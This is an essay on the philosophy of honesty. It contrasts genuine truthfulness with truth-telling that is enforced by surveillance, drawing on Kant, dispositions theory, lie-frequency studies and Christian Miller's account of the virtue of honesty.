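# Honesty as a moral skill and honesty enforced from outside

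## What is the difference between being honest and being made to tell the truth?

Honesty is a character trait that philosophers call a virtue. In everyday life, people earn a reputation for honesty mostly by making statements that turn out to be true, and they lose it when they are caught in a lie. But a person may tell the truth because she cares about not deceiving anyone or because she would not get away with a lie, and she may say exactly the same thing in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether telling the truth for the second reason counts as honesty.

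Suppose two bookkeepers, Ada and Ben, work at different branches of one firm. At the end of the year, an auditor asks each of them 100 questions, and each gives 100 true answers. One question is about the date of a repair bill that reached each branch on 29 December. A December date hurts the year's profit and costs the bookkeeper a bonus, while a January date would do neither. Both say December. Ben does so because the auditor has the bank's records and the repairer's copy of the bill, and would spot a wrong date at once. If she didn't have them, Ben would have said January, but Ada would still have said December.

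The honest person and the person made to tell the truth both have a truth rate of 100 per cent. A truth rate is the share of a person's statements over some period that are true or, on a looser count, sincerely believed. Transcripts of their interviews would show no difference between them. They differ in what each would have said if interviewed under different conditions.

### Truth, sincerity, not misleading, and honesty

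People talking about honesty tend to confuse four things, though each can occur without the next: saying what is true, saying what one believes, not misleading anyone, and having the virtue of honesty.

A statement can be true without being sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses a story by Jean-Paul Sartre as a test case. Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery to mislead them. Gris happens to be there. Ibbieta's statement is true, but he still lies on the traditional definition, which defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it.

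An honest person can also say something false. If Ada copies a figure from a misprinted invoice and reports it in good faith, her statement is false, but she has not lied. An auditor counting errors will mark her down, but one assessing her honesty should not, so it matters whether a truth rate counts true statements or sincere ones.

A sincere speaker can still mislead. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter: a true statement made in order to deceive. Some would also call it a lie, since they count any statement made with intent to deceive as one. Ben could have paltered too when asked when the repair bill came in, by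 saying "I entered it on 4 January". That could be true of a bill that had sat in his tray since December. People can also deceive without making a statement. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which Ellin, a philosopher, counts as deception both actions that convey a false impression and withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion.

Suppose now that Ben did none of this. His answers were true, he believed them, and the auditor left with an accurate picture. He still seems to lack something that Ada has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), people who deal honestly only because they fear being caught, or because they think honesty is the best policy, do not act as an honest person does. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as itself a strong reason not to say something. She also prefers honest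 friends and colleagues, and stories of clever swindles do not amuse her much. She can be tactful and need not announce every truth she knows. The philosopher Christian Miller extends honesty beyond speech. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he describes its core as not intentionally distorting the facts as one takes them to be.

### Dispositions, motives and constraints

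What Ada has and Ben lacks is, on the face of it, a disposition: a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain conditions, which can exist while those conditions are absent. A glass on a shelf is fragile, and may stay fragile for a century without breaking. Two objects can differ in their dispositions purely through what they would do, with no difference in what they have done; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the puzzle of how that can be. The simplest analysis runs as follows:

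> Something is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

Put "tell the truth" for M and "someone asks who cannot check the answer" for C. Ada meets the condition and Ben does not.

The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, and two of them closely resemble Ben's case. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the glass's fragility, which means it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. In the opposite case, from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man within earshot hates the sound styrofoam makes and tears the dish apart whenever anyone strikes it. The dish mimics fragility because it would break if struck. During the audit, the bank's records mask Ben's readiness to lie and also make him mimic honesty. Lewis's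 answer was that breaking shows fragility only when it happens through a direct and standard process, and the man's intervention is not part of such a process. Similarly, telling the truth plausibly shows honesty only when it comes from the speaker's own regard for the truth, and Ben tells it because of the bank's records.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, reply that a glass in its packing is not disposed to break when struck; it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. By the same reasoning, Ben is disposed to tell the truth to people who can check. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how wide a range of conditions the word "honest" covers. In ordinary usage, the range seems to be wide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of a person who tells the truth to her friends and consistently lies to her parents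 and teachers. Few people would call her honest, even though she is reliable among her friends.

Dispositions can also change. Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and that annoyances can make a man irascible until peace and quiet soothe him. Years of audits might therefore change Ben, for better or worse, so what he would do unwatched this year doesn't guarantee what he would do next year.

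A motive is what moves a person on a particular occasion. Ben's motive for saying December is fear of exposure. On another day he might tell an unwelcome truth out of kindness, but that would not make him honest, just as one lapse would not make Ada a liar. Motives do, however, help explain how widely a disposition applies. If someone tells the truth only because they fear exposure, we should expect them to be truthful roughly as long as they think they could be found out.

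External constraint is anything outside a person's own values that keeps them truthful. It works either by deterrence, which leaves lying possible but penalizes it, or by prevention, which makes lying impossible. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, by the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013), describes the same distinction in criminal law. Traditional enforcement relies on telling people that they "shouldn't" break the law, while some newer technology makes it so that they "can't". Rich compares a camera at a traffic light with a device that senses the red light and applies the brakes. Even if the camera catches every offender, Rich classes it as a very effective deterrent, not prevention, because a driver willing to accept the penalty can still go through. The camera can only influence the driver's decision, while the automatic brake stops the car whatever the driver decides.

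The firm relies on deterrence with Ben. He could say January, but he would probably lose his job for it. The firm could switch to prevention by having its software take the date of every bill from the supplier's system and lock the field. Public bodies tend to favor prevention. For example, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the United States audit office's rules for federal managers, give priority to preventive controls.

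Deterrence, unlike prevention, depends on what a person believes. If Ben thinks the auditor's folder holds the bank's records, he will tell the truth even if the folder is empty. If he wrongly thinks it is empty, the records inside will expose his lie but will not have stopped it. A locked field prevents the lie whatever he thinks. So monitoring, which is observation that makes a lie likely to be found out, deters Ben only if he knows about it. He must also care about the consequences of being caught.

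Actual controls often don't divide neatly into those that deter an act and those that make it impossible. Rich treats a car's steering lock as a deterrent because it makes theft harder, but for an unskilled thief it makes theft impossible.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Ben has a predecessor in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else (4:397 in the standard page numbering). Kant grants that the customers are honestly served, but he says this is not enough to show that the merchant acted from duty or from principles of honesty, because the merchant's own advantage required a fixed price. Kant also sets aside affection for the customers as a motive, which leaves self-interest.

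Kant's prudent merchant charges fairly "where there is much commercial traffic". The trade around him constrains him as the bank's records constrain Ben, because customers talk and can go to another shop. If he kept a shop on a remote road where strangers stopped once and never returned, the motive Kant gives him would no longer be a reason to charge the child fairly.

On Kant's account, the merchant's action lacks moral worth. An action has moral worth when the person does it from duty, meaning because it is right. When a person does the right thing for some other reason, the action merely conforms with duty. The worth comes from the maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and not from what the action achieves (4:399–401). Kant argues that other causes could have produced the same good effects without any rational will. For example, a vending machine would also have charged the child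 the going rate.

Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, compares a shopkeeper who gives correct change because he wants to attract customers with one who would prefer to give short change and refrains solely because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Many readers have taken Kant to mean that it is better to do one's duty reluctantly, but Velleman thinks this cannot be right. On his reading, Kant has two kinds of appreciation in mind. When we praise or encourage something, we compare it with other things, and this kind of appreciation suits the shopkeeper who acts from inclination. When we esteem something, we treat it as special and don't rank it against other goods at all, and Kant reserves esteem for action from duty. This leaves open whether a man who wants to cheat his customers is a model of honesty, and followers of Aristotle would say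 that he is not.

An action can be right without having moral worth, as McCarty (2015) points out in *About the Groundwork*, and it can even have moral worth and be wrong, if the person sincerely believed it was her duty. So Kant's view does not imply that Ben wronged the auditor, since he gave her the answer he owed her. Moral worth is also not quite the same as honesty. A common objection to Kant, which McCarty discusses, is that acts of kindness or gratitude deserve moral praise even when duty plays no part in them. Likewise, someone who tells the truth out of affection for the person asking acts without moral worth in Kant's strict sense, but it would be odd to call her dishonest for that reason. The shopkeeper example therefore supports the claim that profitable fair dealing does not show that a dealer is honest, but it would take a further argument to conclude that only duty could make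 him honest.

The child at the counter sees only the price, which doesn't show whether the merchant is acting from duty or self-interest. Kant also remarks that the two are easy to tell apart in cases like the merchant's, but he could tell because he made up the merchant's motives himself.

### Two positions, and what turns on them

On one view, honesty is a pattern of behaviour and its source is irrelevant. Westacott's *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?* presents this view, without adopting it, as a reply to people who worry that surveillance stunts moral growth. On this reply, what matters is what people do, and excessive concern with their desires is a "puritan hangover". The view has a good deal in its favour. False statements do the damage, and a lie prevented by fear does no more damage than one nobody thought of telling. Ben's firm needs correct accounts, and his are correct.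 Motives are also hard to see, sometimes even for the person who has them.

The rival view is that honesty is a disposition that rests on a person's own values and must persist when outside pressure is removed. People who hold this view are slow to call someone honest on the basis of good behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on virtue ethics calls it reckless to attribute a virtue on the basis of even a series of similar actions, such as 100 answers to one auditor, especially without knowing the agent's reasons. A reasonable version of the view requires truthfulness across a wide range of situations, including a fair number in which nobody is checking. If it required honesty under every conceivable temptation, perhaps nobody would qualify. Virtue comes in degrees, and people who are honest when it is hard may still be a little disingenuous about, say, their family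 background.

The choice between these views hardly matters to an auditor who will ask the same questions next year with the same records to hand. She can treat Ada and Ben alike. But it matters if the firm wants one of them to run a new office abroad, where the bank sends no records. Judged by their truth rates, they are equally good candidates. If honesty is only the pattern so far, the firm already knows all there is to know about their honesty, but if it is a disposition, the firm still doesn't know whether either of them has it, which is what it most needs to know. The problem also arises in the ordinary audit, because bank records can settle dates and sums but not whether Ben really expects a slow customer to pay, or whether the auditor failed to ask about something she should have.

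Kant explains why prudence is a poor basis for relying on someone's honesty. Discussing a person tempted to make a promise he does not mean to keep, he distinguishes being truthful from duty from being truthful out of worry about the consequences (4:402–403). He says that abandoning the principle of duty is certainly evil, while abandoning a maxim of prudence "can sometimes be very advantageous", though it is safer to keep to it. Someone who tells the truth out of prudence can therefore lie without breaking his own principle when he expects lying to serve him better. Anyone who depends on him has to keep working out what he thinks she can check, what he stands to gain, and how much he minds the penalty. Many philosophers would say that she relies on him but does not trust him, because reliance is counting on someone's behaviour for any reason, while trust, on most accounts, also involves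 counting on the person's goodwill or commitment.

Not everyone needs to be able to trust the people they deal with. Westacott expects that most people would readily support closer surveillance of incomes to reduce tax evasion, without worrying much about how it affects taxpayers' character, but would object to a husband or wife who monitored their comings and goings. A tax office can manage with taxpayers like Ben as long as it can afford the checks. But a patient who asks her surgeon whether the operation went as planned usually can't check the answer, so she has to trust the surgeon.

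## Can honesty be measured by how often someone tells the truth?

The view that honesty is only a pattern of behaviour resembles a theory in personality psychology. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treat a trait as a summary of what someone has done. For them, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over a period of observation, compared with a norm for such acts. They build on the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that people settle a dispute about someone's character by weighing one set of actual incidents against another. Someone can lapse occasionally and still have the trait, and a single striking act is not enough to establish it.

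To find out which acts belong to a trait, Buss and Craik asked undergraduates to think of, for example, the most dominant people they knew and to list five things those people had done that showed their dominance. They narrowed the answers to 100 acts for each of six traits, and panels of judges rated how good an example each act was. The judges rated forbidding someone to leave the room as a central example of dominance and walking ahead of everybody else as a marginal one. Honesty was not among the six traits, but the method would also apply to it. A list of honest acts would presumably include returning surplus change and admitting a mistake, as well as making true statements. It would also have to account for people who dodge a question or deliberately avoid finding something out. Cooper and colleagues (2023), in a review listed among the Honesty Project's *Research Publications*, count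 both as departures from honesty, although neither is a lie. A truth rate is therefore a rather crude version of Buss and Craik's approach, but it is the version that researchers have come closest to measuring.

Buss and Craik do not think traits explain behaviour. To say that Ada gave the December date "because she is honest" only groups the act with similar ones, and the explanation has to come from something else, such as her genes, motives or role. Their tally also ignores circumstances, so Ada and Ben count as equally honest. Likewise, a young bus driver and an elderly executive count as equally dominant if they perform the same number of dominant acts in the same length of time, however different their working lives are.

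A defender of the frequency view can accept this, because false statements do the damage and motives are hard to see. The auditor is exactly as likely to get the truth from a randomly chosen answer of Ben's as from one of Ada's.

Rates also predict later rates well. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day for a few weeks, on scales from 1 to 7, for traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Each person's ratings form a distribution, and Fleeson proposes treating personality as that whole distribution rather than as one level of behaviour. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from each other. But people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another, which is among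 the highest correlations in psychology.

This supports the frequency view, but most people see the same colleagues, do the same work and face much the same checks from week to week, so a stable average may only mean that their behaviour stays the same while their circumstances do. Correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in a different one were much lower. Fleeson cites a review that consistently found them to be no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, based on evidence that included Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of moral character.

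### What researchers find when they count lies

DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 college students and 70 people from the wider community to keep a diary for a week. Participants recorded every social interaction of ten minutes or more, and every lie, however short the exchange. A lie meant any intentional attempt to mislead someone, even without words. The only lie they could leave out was answering "fine" to a perfunctory "How are you?" The students reported an average of 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. Only one student and six community members recorded no lies all week.

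These are counts of lies, not truth rates, since nobody recorded how many true statements the participants made. DePaulo and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing lies by interactions, because a group that tells twice as many lies may also have twice as many conversations. Students told 0.31 lies per interaction and community members told 0.20. Among the students, women reported more lies a day than men (2.04 against 1.84), but they also had more interactions, and they lied slightly less per interaction (0.30 against 0.32). The gap per interaction was not statistically significant, so it is no evidence of a difference between men and women, but it illustrates how easily a ranking can flip with the choice of denominator.

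Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) object in *The Prevalence of Lying in America* that these ratios are distorted because the diarists logged short exchanges only when they had lied in them. About a tenth of the lies came from short exchanges, so the ratio is probably about right for longer conversations. A more serious limitation is that a count gives every lie the same weight. For example, one participant told a woman having chemotherapy that she looked well, so as not to worry her, and another lied about a price per square foot to make money for a company.

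Serota and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults from an internet panel how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, in line with the diaries. But 59.9 per cent said they had told none, so the median and the most common answer were both zero. 5.3 per cent of the sample told half of all the lies.

The distribution is skewed. Most people told few or no lies and a few told far more, so the mean describes hardly anyone. The 53 people who told half the lies averaged about 16 each. Without them, the mean falls from 1.65 to about 0.87. The idea that a typical American tells one or two lies a day comes largely from averaging many people who told none with a few who told a great many.

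Levine points out in *A Few Prolific Liars* that most people therefore lie less than the average person. In the diary studies, participants tended to say that they lied less often than other people their age, which DePaulo and colleagues had predicted as a form of unrealistic optimism. But the median was below the mean in both samples, so more than half of the participants could have said this truthfully if they were comparing themselves with the mean.

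Skew also makes it harder to judge an individual. Buss and Craik compare a person's tally with a norm. Someone who told one lie yesterday told fewer than the mean in the national survey but more than most respondents, so whether she counts as more honest than usual depends on which norm one picks.

The result also depends on how long people are observed. About 60 per cent of the survey's respondents reported no lies over a day, but only about 5 per cent of the diarists reported none over a week. In a replication, *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 37.4 per cent of participants reported no lies in the past 24 hours, but only 1.8 per cent of that group answered "never" when asked when they had last lied.

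Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for much longer. UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024) reports that participants recorded their lies in an online survey every day for 91 days, for a total of 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. The participants were university students, according to Markowitz (2022). Around three quarters of them consistently told few lies, and almost 90 per cent of the lies were white lies. Lies made up 7 per cent of all communication, which at face value implies an average truth rate of about 93 per cent.

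With so many days per person, the researchers could also separate differences between people from differences between one person's days. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation, and good and bad days for the other 42 per cent. A standard result in psychological measurement, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a sense of what this means for anyone trying to measure a person's lying:

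> reliability of an average over k days = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single day, which on these figures is 0.58. For a week the formula gives about 0.91, assuming that a bad day doesn't affect the next. Lying therefore seems much like the traits Fleeson studied, in that a week is a fairly good sample of a person while a day is a poor one, at least while her circumstances stay the same.

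All of these figures come from people reporting their own lies. Self-report is less worrying for other traits, because observers can corroborate it. Jayawickreme and colleagues (2023) had 183 observers judge 97 people across 22 activities in a laboratory, and the observers' judgements agreed significantly with what those people said about their own behaviour. Reports of lying are harder to corroborate this way, because a successful lie is one that the listener misses. Serota and colleagues expect any bias to be towards under-reporting. Serota and Levine (2014) defend self-reports because they correlate with other measures of lying, though the correlation can be weak. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, for example, the number of big lies people admitted to correlated at only 0.149 with whether they cheated on an anagram task. The main appeal of the frequency view is that it relies on things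 people can observe, but honesty seems harder to observe than most traits.

### When one person has more temptations than another

Suppose somebody had a complete record of what two people said. Carol makes 100 statements, is tempted to lie twice, and lies both times, so 98 per cent of her statements are true. Dan also makes 100 statements, but he is tempted 50 times and lies 10 times, so 90 per cent of his are true. Carol has the higher truth rate, but she resisted neither temptation, while Dan resisted 80 per cent of his.

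If people lie only when something tempts them to, the truth rate works out as follows:

> truth rate = 1 − (share of statements made under temptation × share of temptations that end in a lie)

Carol's truth rate is 1 − (0.02 × 1) = 0.98, and Dan's is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90. The first number in each product is how often the person is tempted to lie, which depends largely on circumstances. The second is how often the person gives in, which is closer to what most people mean by honesty. If Carol and Dan swapped jobs but kept giving in at the same rates, Carol's truth rate would fall to 0.50 and Dan's would rise to 0.996.

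Dan tells five times as many lies as Carol, so she is still the better source of information for anyone who deals with them in their present jobs. The frequency view is misleading only for predicting how honest they would be elsewhere.

Two temptations are too small a sample to show that Carol always gives in. Someone who resists half the time would still give in to both a quarter of the time. Her two temptations may also have been much stronger than any of Dan's. Serota and colleagues suggest that people may try to avoid situations in which they would feel pressure to lie. If Carol turned down a job in sales for that reason, she may deserve some credit for having few temptations, but not if she just has a dull job.

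It is also unclear what should count as a temptation. If it means feeling some pull towards a lie, and Ada never feels any, then her rate of resistance is undefined, because she has had no temptations to resist. It seems better to count the occasions when a person had something to lose by telling the truth, whether or not they felt drawn to lie. The diary studies didn't count these occasions. DePaulo and colleagues counted conversations, and in many conversations people have no reason to lie.

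Even a perfect count of this kind would not distinguish between the two bookkeepers, because both told the truth about the repair bill, though it was to their disadvantage.

### Masks, finks and the disposition to lie

Ben's record is clean because of something outside him, which the simple analysis of dispositions doesn't take into account. When the auditor asked him about a fact that cost him money, he told the truth. The analysis therefore implies that he has no disposition to lie, just as it implies that the glass in its packing is not fragile.

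Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis, and the ways the repairs fail are useful for thinking about surveillance. C. B. Martin's best-known counterexample is a device he called an electro-fink. On the simple analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. An electro-fink fitted to a dead wire senses a touch and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, but the wire is dead until then. The device can also run in reverse, cutting the power to a live wire at the moment of contact, so that no current would flow even though the wire is live. Dispositions are called finkish when the conditions that ought to reveal them make them appear or disappear.

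David Lewis's repair in *Finkish Dispositions* holds the object's own properties fixed. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. A live wire would give a shock if it stayed live, so it counts as live whatever the device would do.

Alexander Bird then argued that a disposition can fail to show even when the object keeps all the relevant properties. Suppose a man swallows a lethal dose of poison and promptly takes an antidote. He survives, even if the poison keeps its chemical structure throughout. Lewis's analysis would seem to imply that the substance was never poisonous, which is absurd. An antidote works much like a mask such as packing material, which also leaves the structure of the glass unchanged.

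If the bank's records are a mask, Ben remains willing to lie throughout the interview. But a similar arrangement could work as a fink. Suppose Ben admires the auditor so much that her presence makes him care about telling the truth, and he stops caring when she leaves. The transcript would be the same, but the two cases would differ if she mentioned halfway through that the bank had lost its records. Ben would start giving false dates if the records had only been masking his willingness to lie, whereas he would keep telling the truth until she left if her presence had changed what he cared about.

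Finks also show a difference between honesty and electricity. Suppose a woman cares about the truth but would stop caring as soon as anyone offered her a large enough bribe. By analogy with the live wire, she is honest until the offer comes. Many people would hesitate to call her honest even before then, because part of what they want from an honest person is honesty that survives being tested, and they don't require a live wire to stay live when tested.

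One objection is that surveillance doesn't work like a mask. Packing material gets between the blow and the glass, whereas the bank's records affect Ben through his own reasoning about what to say. So perhaps his real disposition is to say whatever serves his interests. That disposition isn't masked, since his true answers during the audit show it as much as false answers elsewhere would. This may well be the better description of Ben. Either way, the truth rate still doesn't measure his honesty, because he would lie if the records were missing, and nobody could tell this from his 100 true answers.

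A natural way to test whether Ben has a disposition to lie is to ask whether he would lie if external constraints were removed and his own values stayed the same. The test has to specify what to remove, because removing everything that interferes with lying might include removing Ada's conscience, and without it she might lie too.

### Counting what people would say

Frequency theorists have a partial reply. Buss and Craik allow researchers to break a tally down by type of situation and to record how wide a range of situations a person's acts cover. Ben could then have one truth rate for questions the listener can check and another for questions she can't. Separate rates would distinguish Carol from Dan, whose rates under temptation are 0 and 80 per cent. They would also help with Ben if he had ever worked somewhere without checks. But if auditors have checked every answer he has ever given,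 he has no truth rate for unchecked questions.

The obvious next step is to fill the gap with what Ben would say. Honesty then becomes a rate across possible situations:

> truth rate across possible situations = the sum, over all the situations, of (the weight given to the situation × the chance that the person would tell the truth in it)

With suitable weights, Ada scores well and Ben scores badly, as they should, but choosing the weights is difficult. If they reflect how often each situation comes up in Ben's life, and one question in a thousand goes unchecked, he could lie whenever he wouldn't be checked and still score 99.9 per cent. Equal weights are no better, because there is no fixed list of situations to apply them to. "A stranger asks about money" could be one situation or fifty, depending on how finely one divides it. The sensible choice is to give extra weight to situations that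 test honesty, such as those where a lie would be easy and profitable. But to do that, the theorist needs an idea of what honesty is that doesn't come from counting how often people tell the truth.

She also has to say what makes these figures true, since the interviews never took place. If Ben would lie to someone who couldn't check, that must be because of something about him as he is now, such as what he wants and fears. She can therefore count only possible situations in which those things stay the same, because what he would do after a change of heart is irrelevant to whether he is honest today. This means she is describing his disposition, even though she calls it a rate.

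Buss and Craik come close to granting this when they say that detailed knowledge of how someone's behaviour depends on situations might justify moving from Hampshire's view of dispositions to Gilbert Ryle's. For Ryle, ascribing a disposition to someone means saying what they would probably do in certain circumstances, much as calling a glass brittle means saying that it would probably shatter if a stone hit it. Fleeson's later *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) goes further. It treats the distribution of a person's behaviour as only the descriptive part of a trait, and adds an explanatory part made up of social-cognitive mechanisms, which are roughly the ways people interpret and respond to situations.

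Someone who follows Ryle accepts that honesty depends on what a person would do, which is close to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls robustness. But they can still deny that honesty requires any particular motive. On this view, a man who would tell the truth to anyone purely out of habit, whether or not he was checked, would count as honest.

A stricter frequency theorist could reject the move and stay with Hampshire. On Hampshire's view, calling Ben honest sums up his conduct so far and normally implies only that his character remains the same. This position is consistent, but a manager choosing someone to run the office abroad would then need another word for the quality she is looking for.

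## Which motives make truth-telling honest?

A man who tells the truth to everyone purely out of habit would keep telling it if nobody checked. Many philosophers would still hesitate to credit him with the virtue of honesty, because they think that having a virtue depends partly on why one acts. Christian Miller develops this view in most detail, in his book *Honesty: The Philosophy and Psychology of a Neglected Virtue* (2021). Sungwoo Um, in *Honesty: Respect for the Right Not to Be Deceived*, quotes Miller's definition in full. In plainer words, it runs:

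An honest person is reliably disposed not to intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. Her main reasons for this are virtuous. They are strong enough, hold across a wide enough range of possible situations, and cover all human beings. She has no significant non-virtuous motive for distorting the facts.

Miller claims only that these conditions are necessary, as Byerly (2022) notes in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*. He also expects an honest person to have the abilities that make up practical wisdom, or good judgement about what to do in a particular case.

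### What each clause rules out

"Reliably" covers both stability over time and consistency across situations, as Miller (2020) explains in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*. Ben, who gave the auditor 100 true answers because she had the bank's records, would be stable if he did the same every year until he retired. But he would lie to an auditor who had no records, so he isn't consistent and fails the first clause, whatever his motives.

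The word "intentionally" means that misleading someone by accident is not dishonest. If Ada says "I entered it on 4 January" without noticing that the auditor will take this to be the date the bill arrived, she misleads the auditor but isn't dishonest. According to Byerly, however, an intention in Miller's sense need not be a conscious plan. If Ada chose that sentence because part of her wanted the bonus, she distorted the facts intentionally, even if she never admitted it to herself.

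The phrase "as she sees them" makes honesty depend on what the speaker believes, so Ada's figure from the misprinted invoice doesn't count against her. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, objects that an honest act aims by its nature at expressing the truth, much as a belief aims by its nature at being true. The best examples of a thing with a built-in aim are those that achieve it, so an ideally honest act expresses what is true. On this view, Ada was as honest as she could be, but not ideally honest. This fits what people usually want from an honest informant, who should tell them about the world and not just about the informant's own mind. It also makes ideal honesty partly a matter of luck, because an equally careful bookkeeper with a correct invoice would come closer to the ideal. The dispute doesn't affect the repair bill example, since Ada and Ben both know the date.

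The conditions on strength, robustness and scope exclude people whose good reasons for telling the truth sometimes fail. Someone's regard for the truth may be too weak to outweigh a large bonus, even if it outweighs a small one. The woman whose regard for the truth would vanish at the offer of a bribe may have a strong motive today, but it lacks modal robustness, the property of holding in a range of possible situations as well as in the actual one. A man who is truthful only with his friends has a motive that is too narrow in scope. Ada does well on all three conditions as far as her story goes, though we don't know what she would have done for a bonus ten times the size.

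### Why fear of being caught doesn't count

Miller argues that no self-interested motive makes truth-telling honest. In the Templeton Ideas essay *Honesty has fallen out of fashion, yet it is essential to self-improvement*, his examples include wanting to make a good impression, avoid punishment and secure rewards in the afterlife. He argues that a virtue concerns the heart behind an action as well as the action itself. He cites Kant's shopkeeper and says the same point applies to any other self-interested reason. In *Episode 187* of the unSILOed Podcast, he says that people who stay at the level of self-interest will "never get to virtue", even if they always behave admirably.

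This is more an assertion than an argument, but Um gives two arguments for it. The first is that it is hard to see anything morally praiseworthy in a merchant who is honest only for profit. The second, which resembles Kant's point about prudence, is that a motive that allows lying whenever it is more advantageous can't explain why an honest person is truthful across situations.

Both arguments count against Ben. Ada could have a self-interested motive too, since she may be glad that the true answer also keeps her out of trouble. Miller's definition seems to allow for this, because it requires only that her main reasons be virtuous. If her regard for the truth would have been enough to make her tell it anyway, worrying about trouble doesn't make her less honest.

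### Goods that have to be secure

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) generalizes the argument from reliability. Pettit claims that people provide the goods of attachment, virtue and respect only if they behave well and would still have done so if things had been different. A man who helps you only while it is convenient isn't giving you friendship. One of Pettit's examples is Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, in which Gwendolen adores Jack while believing that his name is Ernest, and makes clear that she couldn't love a Jack. Her affection is real enough, but it depends on something so trivial that it hardly seems to be love.

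Applied to honesty, the claim is roughly this:

> A gives B the benefit of honesty only if A tells B the truth and would still do so in a suitable range of situations where A's interests or inclinations were different.

Ben therefore gives the auditor the truth without giving her honesty. Pettit's earlier work on political freedom suggests what she lacks, even if Ben never lies to her. Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master happens to let him, and Pettit concludes that he isn't free. An auditor who mislaid the bank's records would be in a similar position with Ben, because she would get the truth only if it suited him.

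Someone can be honest without telling the truth in every possible situation. Few people would think Ada less honest because she would lie to save a life, or because she might say anything under a strong enough drug.

One might also doubt that security is what people value here. Suppose the firm made its records so complete that Ben would be caught lying in almost any situation he could face. His truthfulness would be very secure, but the auditor would still not be getting honesty from him. Pettit can answer that the security has to come from Ben's own disposition and not from the firm's records. That seems right, but then being honest depends not only on how robust someone's truthfulness is but also on what makes it robust.

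### The believer who fears God

Esther believes that God sees everything and punishes every lie after death. She often wants to lie but never does. Ben behaves differently when there are no records, but Esther thinks there is always a record. As long as she keeps her faith, she would tell the truth in the office abroad, to strangers, and to people who could never check.

Miller holds that Esther is not honest. According to the John Templeton Foundation's report on his work, he considers motives such as fear of punishment and hope of reward in the afterlife incompatible with honesty. But the argument from reliability is weak against her, because she believes she would never be better off for lying. The case against calling her honest therefore has to rest on the argument about praise. Anyone who thinks honesty is just dependable truthfulness will see no reason to deny that she is honest.

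Esther's belief that God is watching seems best understood as a belief about her circumstances, like Ben's belief about what is in the auditor's folder. Both value their own safety and would lie if they thought it safe. Her belief deters her whether or not God exists, just as Ben's would deter him even if the folder were empty. Removing the constraint on Esther would mean changing her, whereas the bank's records could be taken away without changing Ben, but this difference doesn't seem enough to show that her truthfulness comes from within.

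Christian writers have made much the same criticism of people like Esther. Augustine wrote in a letter that a man who fears hell is afraid of burning, not of sinning. Thomas Aquinas distinguished servile fear, the fear of punishment, from filial fear, the fear of offending God or being separated from him. A believer with filial fear tells the truth because she doesn't want to wrong someone she loves. Miller's list of honest motives includes love and duty, so she could presumably meet his definition, even though she and Esther might both say they are honest because they fear God.

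### Can self-interest be an honest motive after all?

When Miller wrote his 2020 paper, he knew of only two papers on the virtue of honesty from the previous 40 years. One was by the philosopher Tara Smith, who defends honesty on the self-interested grounds that Miller rules out. Smith is a proponent of the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who held that morality should serve a person's own interests. The Objective Standard's *Egoism Explained*, a favourable review of Smith's book on Rand's ethics, describes honesty as a refusal to pretend, to other people or to oneself, that facts are other than they are. The Objective Standard's *Six Clarifying Quotes on Honesty* argues that misrepresenting a fact doesn't change it, and that faking turns people away from facts they must face to be happy. On this view, a person should be honest for the sake of her own happiness, and the case for honesty is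 "completely egoistic".

Smith's egoist is self-interested in a different way from Ben. Ben worries about what the auditor can find out. The egoist thinks that the bill arrived in December whatever anyone says, and that pretending otherwise would be bad for her even if nobody noticed, so she would say December with or without the records. If she is right about where her interests lie, Um's point about reliability doesn't count against her either.

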